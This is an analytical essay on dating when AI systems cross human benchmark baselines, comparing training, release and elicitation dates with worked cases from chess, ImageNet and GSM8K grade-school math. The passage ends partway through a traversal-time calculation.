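# Dating the moment an AI passes a human baseline: training, release or the discovery of a prompting method

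## What is a human-baseline crossing, and which events could date it?

A human-baseline crossing is the first time an AI system scores above a human baseline, which is the score a stated group of people set on the same test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One benchmark can have several baselines, from an untrained volunteer's score to that of the best person tested. The span between the lowest and the highest is the human range, and traversal time is how long AI takes to get from a lower score in that range to a higher one. Traversal time matters because a short one leaves little time between AI that is worse than most people at a task and AI that is better than all of them.

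The date of a crossing depends on which event is used to mark it, as an example from school shows. A girl has arithmetic lessons with her uncle over the summer, and they finish in August. In September she joins a new school, where the class average on the monthly test is 60 out of 100 and the best pupil gets 95. She does every sum in her head and scores 50. In January a teacher tells her to write down her working, and she scores 70, though she has learned no new arithmetic since August. Judged by her test scores, she passed the class average in January. But she already knew enough to pass it in August, and the school could have found this out in September by telling her to write down her working. If she then studies hard and scores 95 in June, her climb from average to best took five months counted from January, or ten counted from August.

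Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise the same difficulty. A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text wrongly. This stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using worked examples or rewards for good answers. The developer may then release the model by letting people download the weights or send requests to the company's computers. When a user types a prompt and gets a reply, the weights do not change.

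A model's score can still rise after its weights are fixed, because the weights determine how it continues a text but not which text it is given. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If the prompt asks for intermediate steps, the model has partial results to build on when it reaches the final answer. Prompting this way sharply raised scores on grade-school math word problems without any new training. Users can also sample many answers and keep the most common one, or build a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or checks its answers. Getting more out of fixed weights is called elicitation. Post-training is not elicitation, because it changes the weights. Developers often keep fine-tuning a product after launch, so a chatbot with one name may run on several sets of weights over its life, each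 with its own training date.

Four dates come out of this history:

- Training date: the day training finished on the earliest weights that anyone has shown to be able to pass the baseline. For the girl this is August.
- Release date: the day people outside the developer could first use the model. For the girl, September.
- Elicitation date: the day someone first made public a score above the baseline that a prompting or scaffolding method had produced. For the girl, January.
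- Method date: the day someone first described the prompting or scaffolding method itself, whatever it scored. Teachers were recommending written working long before the girl was born.

The date a prompting method was discovered cannot by itself establish when a crossing happened. The method may be older than the model's weights, or it may not bring a model up to the baseline when its inventors first try it. The discovery date can, however, help explain why an elicitation date came late. Release and elicitation can come in either order, because a developer can publish a model's score before anyone outside the company can use the model.

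### How AI Impacts dated chess, Go and ImageNet

Earlier measurements of traversal time did not make these distinctions. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is part of a series in which the research group timed AI's progress on a range of tasks. For each task, the researchers picked a low mark and a high mark, then used rating lists, matches and contest results to find the years in which programs first reached them. The dates for five of the tasks are as follows.

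| Task | Low mark reached | High mark reached | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess players have Elo ratings, which infer a player's strength from results against rated opponents. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner, through 1500 for an average player, to the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Most people remember May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts did not use that date because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. It chose 2006, when a program named Rybka was rated 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. Using the match would have cut the traversal time from 49 years to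 40. The date for the lower end, 1957, is less certain. It comes from an apparently unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 around 1950.

Go had no such rating list. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, took the upper date from May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace concedes that this win does not make AlphaGo the better player overall, but adds that in October 2017 a new version beat the May one in 89 games out of 100, odds of about 8 to 1. If odds multiply from one pairing to the next, as in the Elo model, the new version would be the favourite against Ke Jie as long as the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating him in any one game. Since the May version had just won the match, 2017 seems a reasonable year. The lower date rests on informed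 guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki.

The upper dates for the other two games each depend on a single match. In draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 and took the title when Tinsley withdrew with cancer. Those draws put Chinook close to the best player's level, slightly short of a crossing. For StarCraft, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) used DeepMind's 2018 win over a professional who seems to have finished 13th on that year's circuit, and therefore described the level as "high professional". That match doesn't show when AI passed the best player.

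Nobody asked when the winning system finished training in any of these cases, and they hardly needed to. A team built each program for one task, tested it on that task throughout, and took it to a match or contest when it seemed good enough. The way to use each program was part of its design, so outsiders could not make a program like Rybka play better by discovering a new prompt years later. Deep Blue barely had a training date in the modern sense, since engineers wrote and tuned most of it by hand. IBM never sold it, so the match also has to count as its public debut.

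ImageNet, the only one of the five tasks that isn't a game, shows how close together the dates were. In the ImageNet contest, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses per picture, and its error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI passed untrained people in 2012, when the network AlexNet won with an error of 15.3%, and passed a trained person, whose error was 5.1%, in 2015. He, Zhang and colleagues published the first result below 5.1% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* in February 2015. Their largest network took three to four weeks to train.

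Even here there was some elicitation, though nobody used the word. When He and colleagues averaged their largest network's answers over ten crops of each picture, its error was 7.38%. Averaging over many more crops at several sizes cut the same network's error to 5.71%, still worse than the human baseline. The team got below that baseline, to 4.94%, only by pooling six networks. Without the gain from using fixed weights in a better way, the paper would have had no crossing to report. But the same team trained the networks, worked out how to test them and reported both in one paper, so any gap between the training date and the published score was probably weeks or a few months.

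AI Impacts cites a different network for 2015, which He's team described that December with an error of 4.5%. The substitution doesn't affect the series, which uses whole years. But a ten-month difference, though negligible compared with the 49 years for chess, is more than a quarter of the three years for ImageNet.

### No crossing before the test

Whichever date one prefers, nobody can observe a crossing until the benchmark exists and a person has taken it. The ImageNet contest began in 2010. The human score, an error rate of 5.1%, came four years later, when Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had two people learn the categories and label test pictures by hand. If a laboratory had trained a network in 2012 that could reach 4%, it would have held the contest record, but there would have been no human score to compare it with.

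AI Impacts set the low mark for ImageNet by having five people try the task for its 2020 page. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%, or an error of 19%. AlexNet therefore crossed this baseline eight years before it was set, and the crossing is known only because AlexNet's contest score was on record. The five people were not a random sample. If AI Impacts had used the best score instead of the median, AlexNet would have missed the mark, and the three-year traversal would have been shorter.

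A training date earlier than the test is thus a claim about what the weights would have scored if the test had existed. Sometimes people can check this by keeping the old weights and running them on the new test. The definition above uses the earliest weights *anyone has shown* to be able to pass because a new experiment on an old model can make the training date earlier without changing that model's release date.

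A model's score can also change when its answers are regraded. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked all 676 apparent mistakes of one ImageNet model with a panel of five reviewers. They judged 298 of these to be correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official labels. Regrading raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, with the same weights and answers. A model could therefore cross a human baseline without any new training, release or prompting method.

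Newer benchmarks bring the limit much closer to the crossing. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that experts scored 65% on it (74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves) and the best model 39%, and that leading models passed the experts within roughly a year. From this and similar cases, Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or beyond in one to two years. That seems right, but GPQA can only measure progress from its release, when models were already part of the way to expert level. The starting score could not have been much lower, because the questions have four options and random guessing would be expected to score 25%. Skilled people from other fields got 21.9% on GPQA's hardest subset, according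 to a table of human scores that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled for a March 2026 analysis. A program that picked at random would be expected to beat them, so there is no date on which AI passed their score.

### Whose score?

The same table shows how widely human scores can vary. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the exam's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On the MATH benchmark, which consists of competition problems, each of the two baselines is a single person. A doctoral student in computer science scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

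Passing an average person and passing the best one are therefore separate crossings, often years apart. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put models and people on one scale, using only technical and scientific benchmarks, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. Top performers were still ahead at the time of the analysis. The gaps between these dates are useful, but the estimates for most of the human groups are based on two to four scores each, and the lab warns that the scores come from studies with very different time limits and tools.

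One remedy is to fix the group of people in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would give a sound baseline for ordinary adults, but it would not show how well the best people perform. Few existing baselines come close to the proposed standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes small convenience samples and missing error estimates, and concludes that any claim of "human-level" AI depends on the benchmark and on who took it.

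ImageNet is an example. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two labelers, and the 5.1% baseline is the error rate of the better one on 1,500 pictures. Its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, several times the margin by which the 2015 result beat the baseline. The other labeler missed 31 of 258 pictures (12%). GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, missed 15 of the same 258, so by that labeler's score, AI had already crossed the trained-human baseline when the baseline was first published.

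Whether a model has passed an expert baseline also depends on which experts were tested. On GPQA's hardest subset, the benchmark's own experts scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A model that scores 75% has passed OpenAI's group but not the benchmark's, whatever date is given to its training.

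## How does the choice of date change the measured speed?

For a given test, grading method and pair of human baselines, the traversal time is the gap between the date AI passes the lower baseline and the date it passes the upper one. Release and elicitation dates usually fall later than training dates, but using them changes the length of the gap only if one end moves further than the other.

Let t₁ be the training date at the lower mark and t₂ the training date at the upper mark. Let d₁ and d₂ be the lags at the two marks, meaning the waits from those training dates to the release or to the first published passing score. The later dates are then t₁ + d₁ and t₂ + d₂, and the gap between them is

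(t₂ + d₂) − (t₁ + d₁) = (t₂ − t₁) + (d₂ − d₁).

The traversal time by release or elicitation date equals the traversal time by training date, plus the lag at the upper mark, minus the lag at the lower mark. The schoolgirl's lag was five months at the class average and zero at the top score, so her ten months by training date become 10 + (0 − 5) = 5 months by test scores.

Using release dates instead of training dates changes the measured speed only if the lag between training and release differs from one crossing to the next. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. If every developer waited seven months, release dates would place every crossing seven months late, but the measured time between crossings would still be right.

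The formula is simple arithmetic on dates, so it holds even when the first published passing score comes from a different model than the earliest capable weights. On a single test, any score above the upper mark is also above the lower mark, so the lower mark's elicitation date can't be later than the upper mark's. The same is true of training dates, because weights that can pass the upper mark can also pass the lower one. A shrinking lag can therefore reduce a traversal time to zero but not below, as long as both dates are of the same kind.

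### Two invented cases

In the first case, a laboratory finishes training weights A in January 2020. Asked plainly, the model falls short of the lower mark. It goes on falling short until January 2022, when somebody finds a prompt that carries it over and publishes the score. Another laboratory, meanwhile, finishes training weights B in July 2021 and releases them in January 2022, and they pass the upper mark at once with no special prompt. (Where a model needs no special prompt, the day of its first published passing score can stand in for the elicitation date.)

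Measured by training date, AI took 18 months to go from the lower human mark to the upper (January 2020 to July 2021). Measured by elicitation date, it took no time, because both passing scores appeared in January 2022. The lag between training and elicitation was 24 months at the lower mark and six at the upper, and that 18-month difference cancels the 18 months between the training dates. Anyone who followed only the published scores would have seen AI go from worse than the weakest group to better than the strongest within a month, and might have concluded that a training breakthrough had just happened, when the discovery that month was a prompt that worked on two-year-old weights.

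The second case has only one set of weights. They pass the lower mark on release, and two years later somebody finds a prompt that gets them past the upper mark. The traversal time is zero by training date, because the weights could pass both marks from the day they were finished, and 24 months by elicitation date. Delaying the release doesn't change either figure. If the developer released the model at once, the lags are 0 and 24 months, and if it waited half a year, they are 6 and 30, which still differ by 24.

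A traversal time of zero by training date means that the improvement from one finished model to the next covered the whole range of skill, though the model didn't necessarily acquire that skill in an instant.

Elicitation dates make progress look faster than training dates do when the lag between training and elicitation is shorter at the upper mark than at the lower one, and slower when it is longer. A general prompting method discovered partway between the marks tends to shorten the lag, because older weights were trained before it existed, while developers can apply it to newer weights from the start. The lag is more likely to grow when reaching the upper mark requires an elaborate scaffold that nobody has built yet.

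Newer models may depend less on clever prompts, but the evidence is limited and mixed. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk and Oertel, 2026) tested five ways of prompting on three pairs of older and newer models, including a plain question and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model little, and some made it worse. A developer whose model does its best work on a plain question doesn't have to wait for anyone to discover a prompt, so this would point to shrinking lags. But the newer Qwen model still gained substantially from some structured prompts, and the results for the Mistral pair were mixed. The study also measured how much prompts helped, not how long people took to find them. The direction of the change probably has to be worked out separately for each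 test.

### How much a seven-month change matters

Suppose the lag between training and release changes by seven months, the length of GPT-4's lag, because one developer releases its model on the day training ends and another holds its model back. That change is about 2% of a 30-year traversal, roughly what Grace found for Go, which is too little to notice. It is 19% of a three-year traversal like the one AI Impacts found for ImageNet, and 64% of a traversal that took 11 months by training date. In the 11-month case, release dates would give 18 months if the lag grew and 4 months if it shrank, so the measured speed of the same progress could differ more than fourfold.

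The same arithmetic applies to trend lines. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. They plotted these horizons against the dates developers first announced the models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. A constant lag between training and announcement would shift the line without changing its slope. If the lag had grown steadily by seven months over the six years, the doubling time by training date would be about 187 days, well within the paper's margin of error of 166 to 240 days.

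A change in the lag between training and announcement distorts the measured speed more over a shorter period. METR (2026), the evaluation group behind that paper, later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the lag grew by seven months over two years, a doubling time of 89 days by announcement date would be 63 days by training date. If the lag shrank by seven months, it would be 115 days. These changes are hypothetical, and the real lag may have changed much less. But the faster AI improves, the smaller the change in lag needed to distort the measured rate.

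### Why training dates can only move earlier

Retesting weights older than the ones that set the training date can make that date earlier but not later. If the older weights pass, the date moves back to the day the developer finished them. If they fail, the date stays the same because the newer weights still pass.

Palaeontologists face the same asymmetry. The oldest known fossil of a group gives only a minimum age for it, as Marshall (2019) explains in *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*. An older find raises that minimum, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the group is no older, because fossils usually become scarcer towards a group's beginning. A failed retest of old weights is similarly weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because a better prompt might have worked.

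The rule assumes that the original passing result was sound. If the answers turn out to have been in the model's training data, its score no longer counts and the date may have to move later. The rule also needs a fixed test, because changing the test means dating the crossing again. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. If the threshold had been five minutes, GPT-4 would have passed on the old tasks but not on the new ones, and the crossing would have moved to a later model, although the uncertainty ranges for both GPT-4 estimates include five minutes.

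Each date can only move earlier, but the traversal time between them can grow or shrink. In the first invented case, suppose a retest shows that weights finished in January 2021 can also pass the upper mark. The traversal time by training date drops from 18 months to 12. If another retest then shows that weights from January 2019 can pass the lower mark, it rises to 24 months. The elicitation dates stay in January 2022 because a new experiment on old weights cannot change when the first passing scores came out.

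### Which way the missing retests bias the result

Every known training date for a crossing is either right or too late. The measured traversal time therefore equals the true time plus the error in the upper mark's date minus the error in the lower mark's date. AI crossed the upper mark more recently, so people have usually had less time to retest the weights that came just before that crossing. If this makes the upper mark's error larger, the traversal time by training date is too long, and AI's progress looks slower than it was. Later retests should tend to shorten the measured time.

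Recent models start with little outside testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen lists several outside evaluations before release that took one or two weeks. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testing after release can be slow. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a new model may go unmeasured for some time or be skipped, and that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators with limited time will probably test the newest model, and few will go back to check whether the previous one could have passed with a better prompt.

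The lag at a recent AI crossing can look too short because the retest that would show older weights were already capable hasn't happened yet. Epidemiologists call a closely related problem right truncation. During an epidemic, they can measure the time from infection to symptoms only in people who already have symptoms, so recent infections with long incubation periods are missing from the data and the average delay looks too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from early 2020 that put the mean incubation period of COVID-19 at 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after it. Epidemiologists can make this correction because they have many infections and can estimate how delays are distributed. There are far fewer AI crossings, and their lags depend on what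 people happened to try, so a similar correction would be mostly guesswork.

The measured traversal time can also end up too short if early models disappear before anyone tries later prompts on them, while people can still retest the models near the upper mark. Any error at the lower mark then becomes permanent. For its January 2026 update, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and none from before 2023. Some models were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. For tests where the early weights remain available, the measured time seems more likely to be too long.

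### Mixing two kinds of date

All of this assumes that both marks have the same kind of date. If they don't, the result includes a whole lag instead of the difference between two lags. The first invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the developer had released weights A in July 2020, so that A and B were both released six months after training. The table gives the traversal time, in months, for every pairing of dates.

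| Lower mark dated by | Upper mark by training | Upper mark by release | Upper mark by elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Release | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Elicitation | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Dating the lower mark by training and the upper mark by release adds B's six-month delay to the 18 months. Dating the lower mark by elicitation and the upper mark by training subtracts A's 24-month delay, so AI appears to pass the best people six months before it passes the weakest.

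Reversals like this happen outside AI. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated hunters who arrive on a continent and wipe out a prey species 514 years later. With 30 dated archaeological sites and 30 dated animal remains, the oldest site typically dated to 486 years after the hunters arrived, and the youngest remains to 58 years before the extinction. The apparent gap was 514 − 486 − 58 = −30 years, so the animals seemed to die out before the hunters came. The errors added up because the arrival date was too late and the extinction date too early. If both dates had been too late, the errors would have partly cancelled.

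Real AI data can pair one model's score with another model's date. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when Kwa and colleagues wanted to test them, so they tested the closest available models and plotted the results at the original models' dates. The error is small if the substitutes perform the same as the originals, as OpenAI advertises. If the substitutes were better, the early points are too high and the growth since then looks slower than it was.

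The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Its "Publication date" column gives the date a model was published, announced or released, and no column gives the date training finished. The interval between two entries may therefore run from the publication of a paper to the release of a product. When Epoch AI knows only the year, it enters 1 July. Two such models from consecutive years would appear exactly a year apart, though the true gap could be anything from a day to almost two years.

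## When did language models pass schoolchildren at grade-school math?

Judged by published scores, language models passed schoolchildren at math word problems in April 2022. The evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of problems that OpenAI published in October 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes the set, which has 7,500 problems for training models and about 1,000 for testing them, all written by people. In one example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver has to work out that she baked 8 dozen cookies, or 96, and that each person gets 6. Every problem takes two to eight steps like these and needs little more than basic arithmetic. The solver must give a number rather than choose from a list, so guessing almost never works.

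### The children's 60%

The human baseline comes from OpenAI's announcement of the GSM8K dataset. OpenAI tested a small sample of volunteers aged 9 to 12 on problems from it, and they scored 60%. OpenAI's best system scored 55% on the same problems.

That system used two copies of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the first copy on the training problems to write out solutions. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number. They then trained the second copy, called the verifier, to predict these marks. On a test problem, the first copy wrote 100 solutions and the system gave the one the verifier rated highest. The system also had a calculator. Training changed the weights of both copies, so this was post-training rather than elicitation. The system still scored five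 points below the children.

The 60% figure is a weak baseline. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the number of children nor the number of problems they tried. If the children gave 100 answers in total, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and their 60% would be compatible with a true average from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because answers from the same child tend to be right or wrong together. Volunteers may also be keener on math than their classmates.

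The problems the children attempted seem to have been typical of GSM8K. *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's system scored 57% on GSM8K as a whole, close to its 55% on the children's problems. If those problems had been unusually easy or hard, the two scores would probably have been further apart.

Older pupils should do much better than 60%. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, though this was a judgement, not a test result. But no one should expect a perfect score, because some of the problems are faulty. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve all the problems a second time, and fixed or removed any that produced a different answer. When they rechecked a smaller set, the contractors still disagreed on 1.7%. They took this as the share with serious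 errors or ambiguities, and acknowledged that more might have subtle ones. The practical ceiling is therefore about 98%.

### Three ways to answer one problem

In another GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? The right answer is $18. There are three ways to get an answer from a model without changing its weights.

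With plain prompting, the researcher puts a few solved problems before Janet's problem, each a question followed by the bare answer. The model continues the pattern and writes a number straight away, so it has to do all the arithmetic inside the network before it writes the first digit.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the solved problems in the prompt. In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight of them with the working included. In one example, a car park has three cars and two more arrive, and the solution adds 3 and 2 before giving the answer 5. A large model given these examples writes out working for Janet's problem too. It subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 to get 9 eggs, then multiplies 9 by $2. The 9 is already part of its input when it multiplies, so the last step is as easy as a one-step problem.

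Chain of thought seems to have helped because the model used the intermediate steps, and it seems to have needed them in words. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, an earlier Google language model with 137 billion weights, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with plain prompting and 14.3% with chain of thought. To check whether the model benefited just from writing more before it answered, they replaced the working in the examples with a row of dots, and it scored 6.4%. If the working had helped by bringing up facts the model learned in training, it should also have helped when written after the answer, but the score was then 6.1%. Asking for only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%.

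Self-consistency adds a vote among several chains of thought. A model that always chooses the likeliest next piece of text produces one chain for each prompt. If it instead picks at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often, it writes a different chain each time. Li and colleagues show three chains for Janet's problem. One subtracts 3 and 4 from 16 in a single step, gets 9 eggs and answers $18. Another adds 3 and 4, gets 7 and multiplies that by $2 to answer $14, mistaking the eggs Janet has used for the eggs she sells. The last subtracts 3 to get 13, then 4 to get 9, and also answers $18, which wins the vote two to one.

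Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and kept the most common final number. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to reach the same number by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different numbers, so the right answer can win even if most chains are wrong. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and the rest are split evenly among six wrong numbers, at 10% each. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right number will almost always win a vote over 40 attempts. If one wrong number came up in half of the attempts, though, the vote would usually be wrong, and more samples would make that more likely.

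Choosing the most common answer from 40 attempts doesn't give a model an unfair advantage over a child, because the model submits only one answer, without any information about which attempts were right. A child could fairly do the same after working a sum several times. The main drawback of the vote is the computing power needed to generate 40 times as many chains.

### PaLM passes, but only with the vote

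In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. With plain prompting it solved 17.9% of GSM8K's test problems. With chain-of-thought prompting it solved 56.9% in Wei and colleagues' tests, and 58.6% when they used a calculator to redo its arithmetic. Google's announcement gave 58%. All of these scores are below the children's 60%.

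Wang and colleagues used voting to raise PaLM's chain-of-thought score from 56.5% to 74.4%, an average over ten runs. The result appeared in a version of their paper dated 6 April 2022 and is the earliest known GSM8K score above the children's. Nobody had retrained PaLM since it scored 17.9%, so it went from far below the children to well above them because of how the researchers asked.

The chain-of-thought prompt helped only the larger models. Wei and colleagues tested it on three sizes of PaLM. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, dropped from 4.9% to 4.1%, while the middle one, with 62 billion, improved from 9.6% to 29.9% and the largest from 17.9% to 56.9%. The models' mistakes help to explain the difference. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire. The prompt had shown the middle and largest models how to lay out their working, but the middle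 one multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, dated 28 January 2022, already described chain-of-thought prompting, but its best GSM8K score was LaMDA's 14.8%, or 19.5% with a calculator. A model first beat the children's score ten weeks later, when researchers applied the method to a much stronger model and added the vote. Dating the crossing to the January paper would have put AI ahead of the children when the paper's best score was a third of theirs.

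### Did the 2020 GPT-3 already have the ability?

Results from Li and colleagues show that the original GPT-3 did not reach the children's baseline even with well-designed prompts, although people often tell this history as though it could do grade-school math from 2020 and only lacked the right prompt. Li and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they write that large models already have reasoning abilities, which well-designed prompts can bring out. That is a good description of PaLM. The table combines their scores with those of Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and gives a range where two or more of the teams tested the same model in the same way.

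| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought, one answer | Chain of thought with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci, the 2020 original) | – | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| code-davinci-001 | – | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3–17.1% | 27.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6% | 37.1–46.9% | 58.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.5–56.9% | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7% | 55.3–63.1% | 76.7–78.0% |

With chain of thought and a vote over 100 samples, the original GPT-3 solved 18.9% of the problems, less than a third of the children's score. Li and colleagues then used five different prompts per problem and trained a separate, much smaller model to judge each chain and each step in it, so that better chains counted for more in the vote. This raised GPT-3's score to 30.9%, about half the children's score.

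A better prompt might still get the original GPT-3 past the children, but that seems unlikely, because the methods that worked for PaLM left it 29 points short. It came close to 60% only after Cobbe and colleagues trained it further on thousands of GSM8K problems, and it still didn't reach that score.

Much of the confusion probably comes from names. OpenAI kept training and releasing models for two years after GPT-3 came out in 2020, and researchers filed many of them under "GPT-3". Wang and colleagues list both code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 as GPT-3 models, although code-davinci-002 scored more than three times as high with the vote. The 78% score on GSM8K belongs to code-davinci-002, a later model from the Codex series, which OpenAI built for writing programs. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI had not disclosed its size. Someone who reads that GPT-3 scored 78% may wrongly conclude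 that the ability lay unnoticed for about two years.

Mistakenly crediting the 2020 weights with passing the children would move the training date for the lower mark back by nearly two years. The traversal time from the children's score to any higher mark would then seem nearly two years longer. On the evidence in the table, AI progressed much faster than that when measured by training date.

It is a close call whether code-davinci-002 could beat the children without a vote. With chain of thought, it scored 63.1% in Wei and colleagues' tests, 60.1% in Wang and colleagues' and 55.3% in Li and colleagues'. The two Google teams used the same eight handwritten examples, while Li and colleagues used five from GSM8K's training problems. It is hard to date a crossing that depends on which examples the researcher chooses. With a vote, the model scored at least 76.7% whichever team tested it, so it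 beat the children with either set of examples.

The scores are also easy to date wrongly. Wei and colleagues first posted their paper in January 2022 and Wang and colleagues posted theirs in March, but the 63.1% and the 78.0% appear only in later revisions. The earliest known passing score for code-davinci-002 is the 76.7% in Li and colleagues' paper, which is dated 6 June 2022. Dating the 78.0% to March, when the self-consistency paper first appeared, would place this model's crossing too early.

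### The dates for PaLM, code-davinci-002 and GPT-4

The upper mark used here is 90%, a round number rather than a score measured in any group of people. It is well above the children's results and low enough to allow for faulty problems in the test. GPT-4 passed it in March 2023, when OpenAI released the model and reported a GSM8K score of 92% with chain-of-thought examples in the prompt.

OpenAI disclosed that it had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pre-training text, which gave GPT-4 an advantage over the models in the table. The training set doesn't contain the test problems, so GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating answers it had seen. But it was trained on problems by the same writers, while PaLM and code-davinci-002 got their scores with a handful of examples in the prompt. GPT-4's 92% may therefore overstate how well it would do on grade-school problems from elsewhere. Without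 that training it might not have reached 90%, since it cleared that mark by only two points on a test with a standard error of a little under one point.

The table gives the known dates for each model at the mark it passed.

| Model and mark | Training date | Release date | First published score above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 60% | before the April 2022 announcement | about a year after the announcement, if at all | no later than 6 April 2022 |
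| code-davinci-002, 60% | no later than 21 May 2022 | no later than 21 May 2022 | no later than 6 June 2022 |
| GPT-4, 90% | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |

Several of these dates are bounds. PaLM must have finished training before Google announced its results, perhaps by weeks or many months. The bound for code-davinci-002 comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), which used the model to turn written commands into sequences of actions. A version of the paper is dated 21 May 2022. The team worked at Google, so by that day OpenAI had finished training the model and people outside OpenAI could use it. The true dates are probably earlier, since the team needed time to run the experiments and write them up.

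### From 60% to 90% by each date

For each kind of date, the first model to pass a mark sets the date. The results are as follows.

| Dates used | AI passes 60% | AI passes 90% | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | before April 2022 (PaLM, or code-davinci-002 if it finished earlier) | August 2022 (GPT-4) | at least 4 months |
| Release | by 21 May 2022 (code-davinci-002) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | at least 9 months |
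| Elicitation | by 6 April 2022 (PaLM with the vote) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | about 11 months |

The 11-month interval from PaLM's passing score to GPT-4's is the most reliable of the three, because both scores were published. PaLM was announced in the same month as its passing score, so counting from the announcement also gives 11 months.

It would be tempting to say that training dates cut this to four months, from April to August 2022. But April 2022 is when Google announced PaLM and not when it finished training it, so that subtraction mixes two kinds of date. Let L be the number of months between the end of PaLM's training and April 2022. GPT-4's lag was seven months. With these lags, the formula for traversal time becomes

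11 = T + 7 − L, which gives T = 4 + L,

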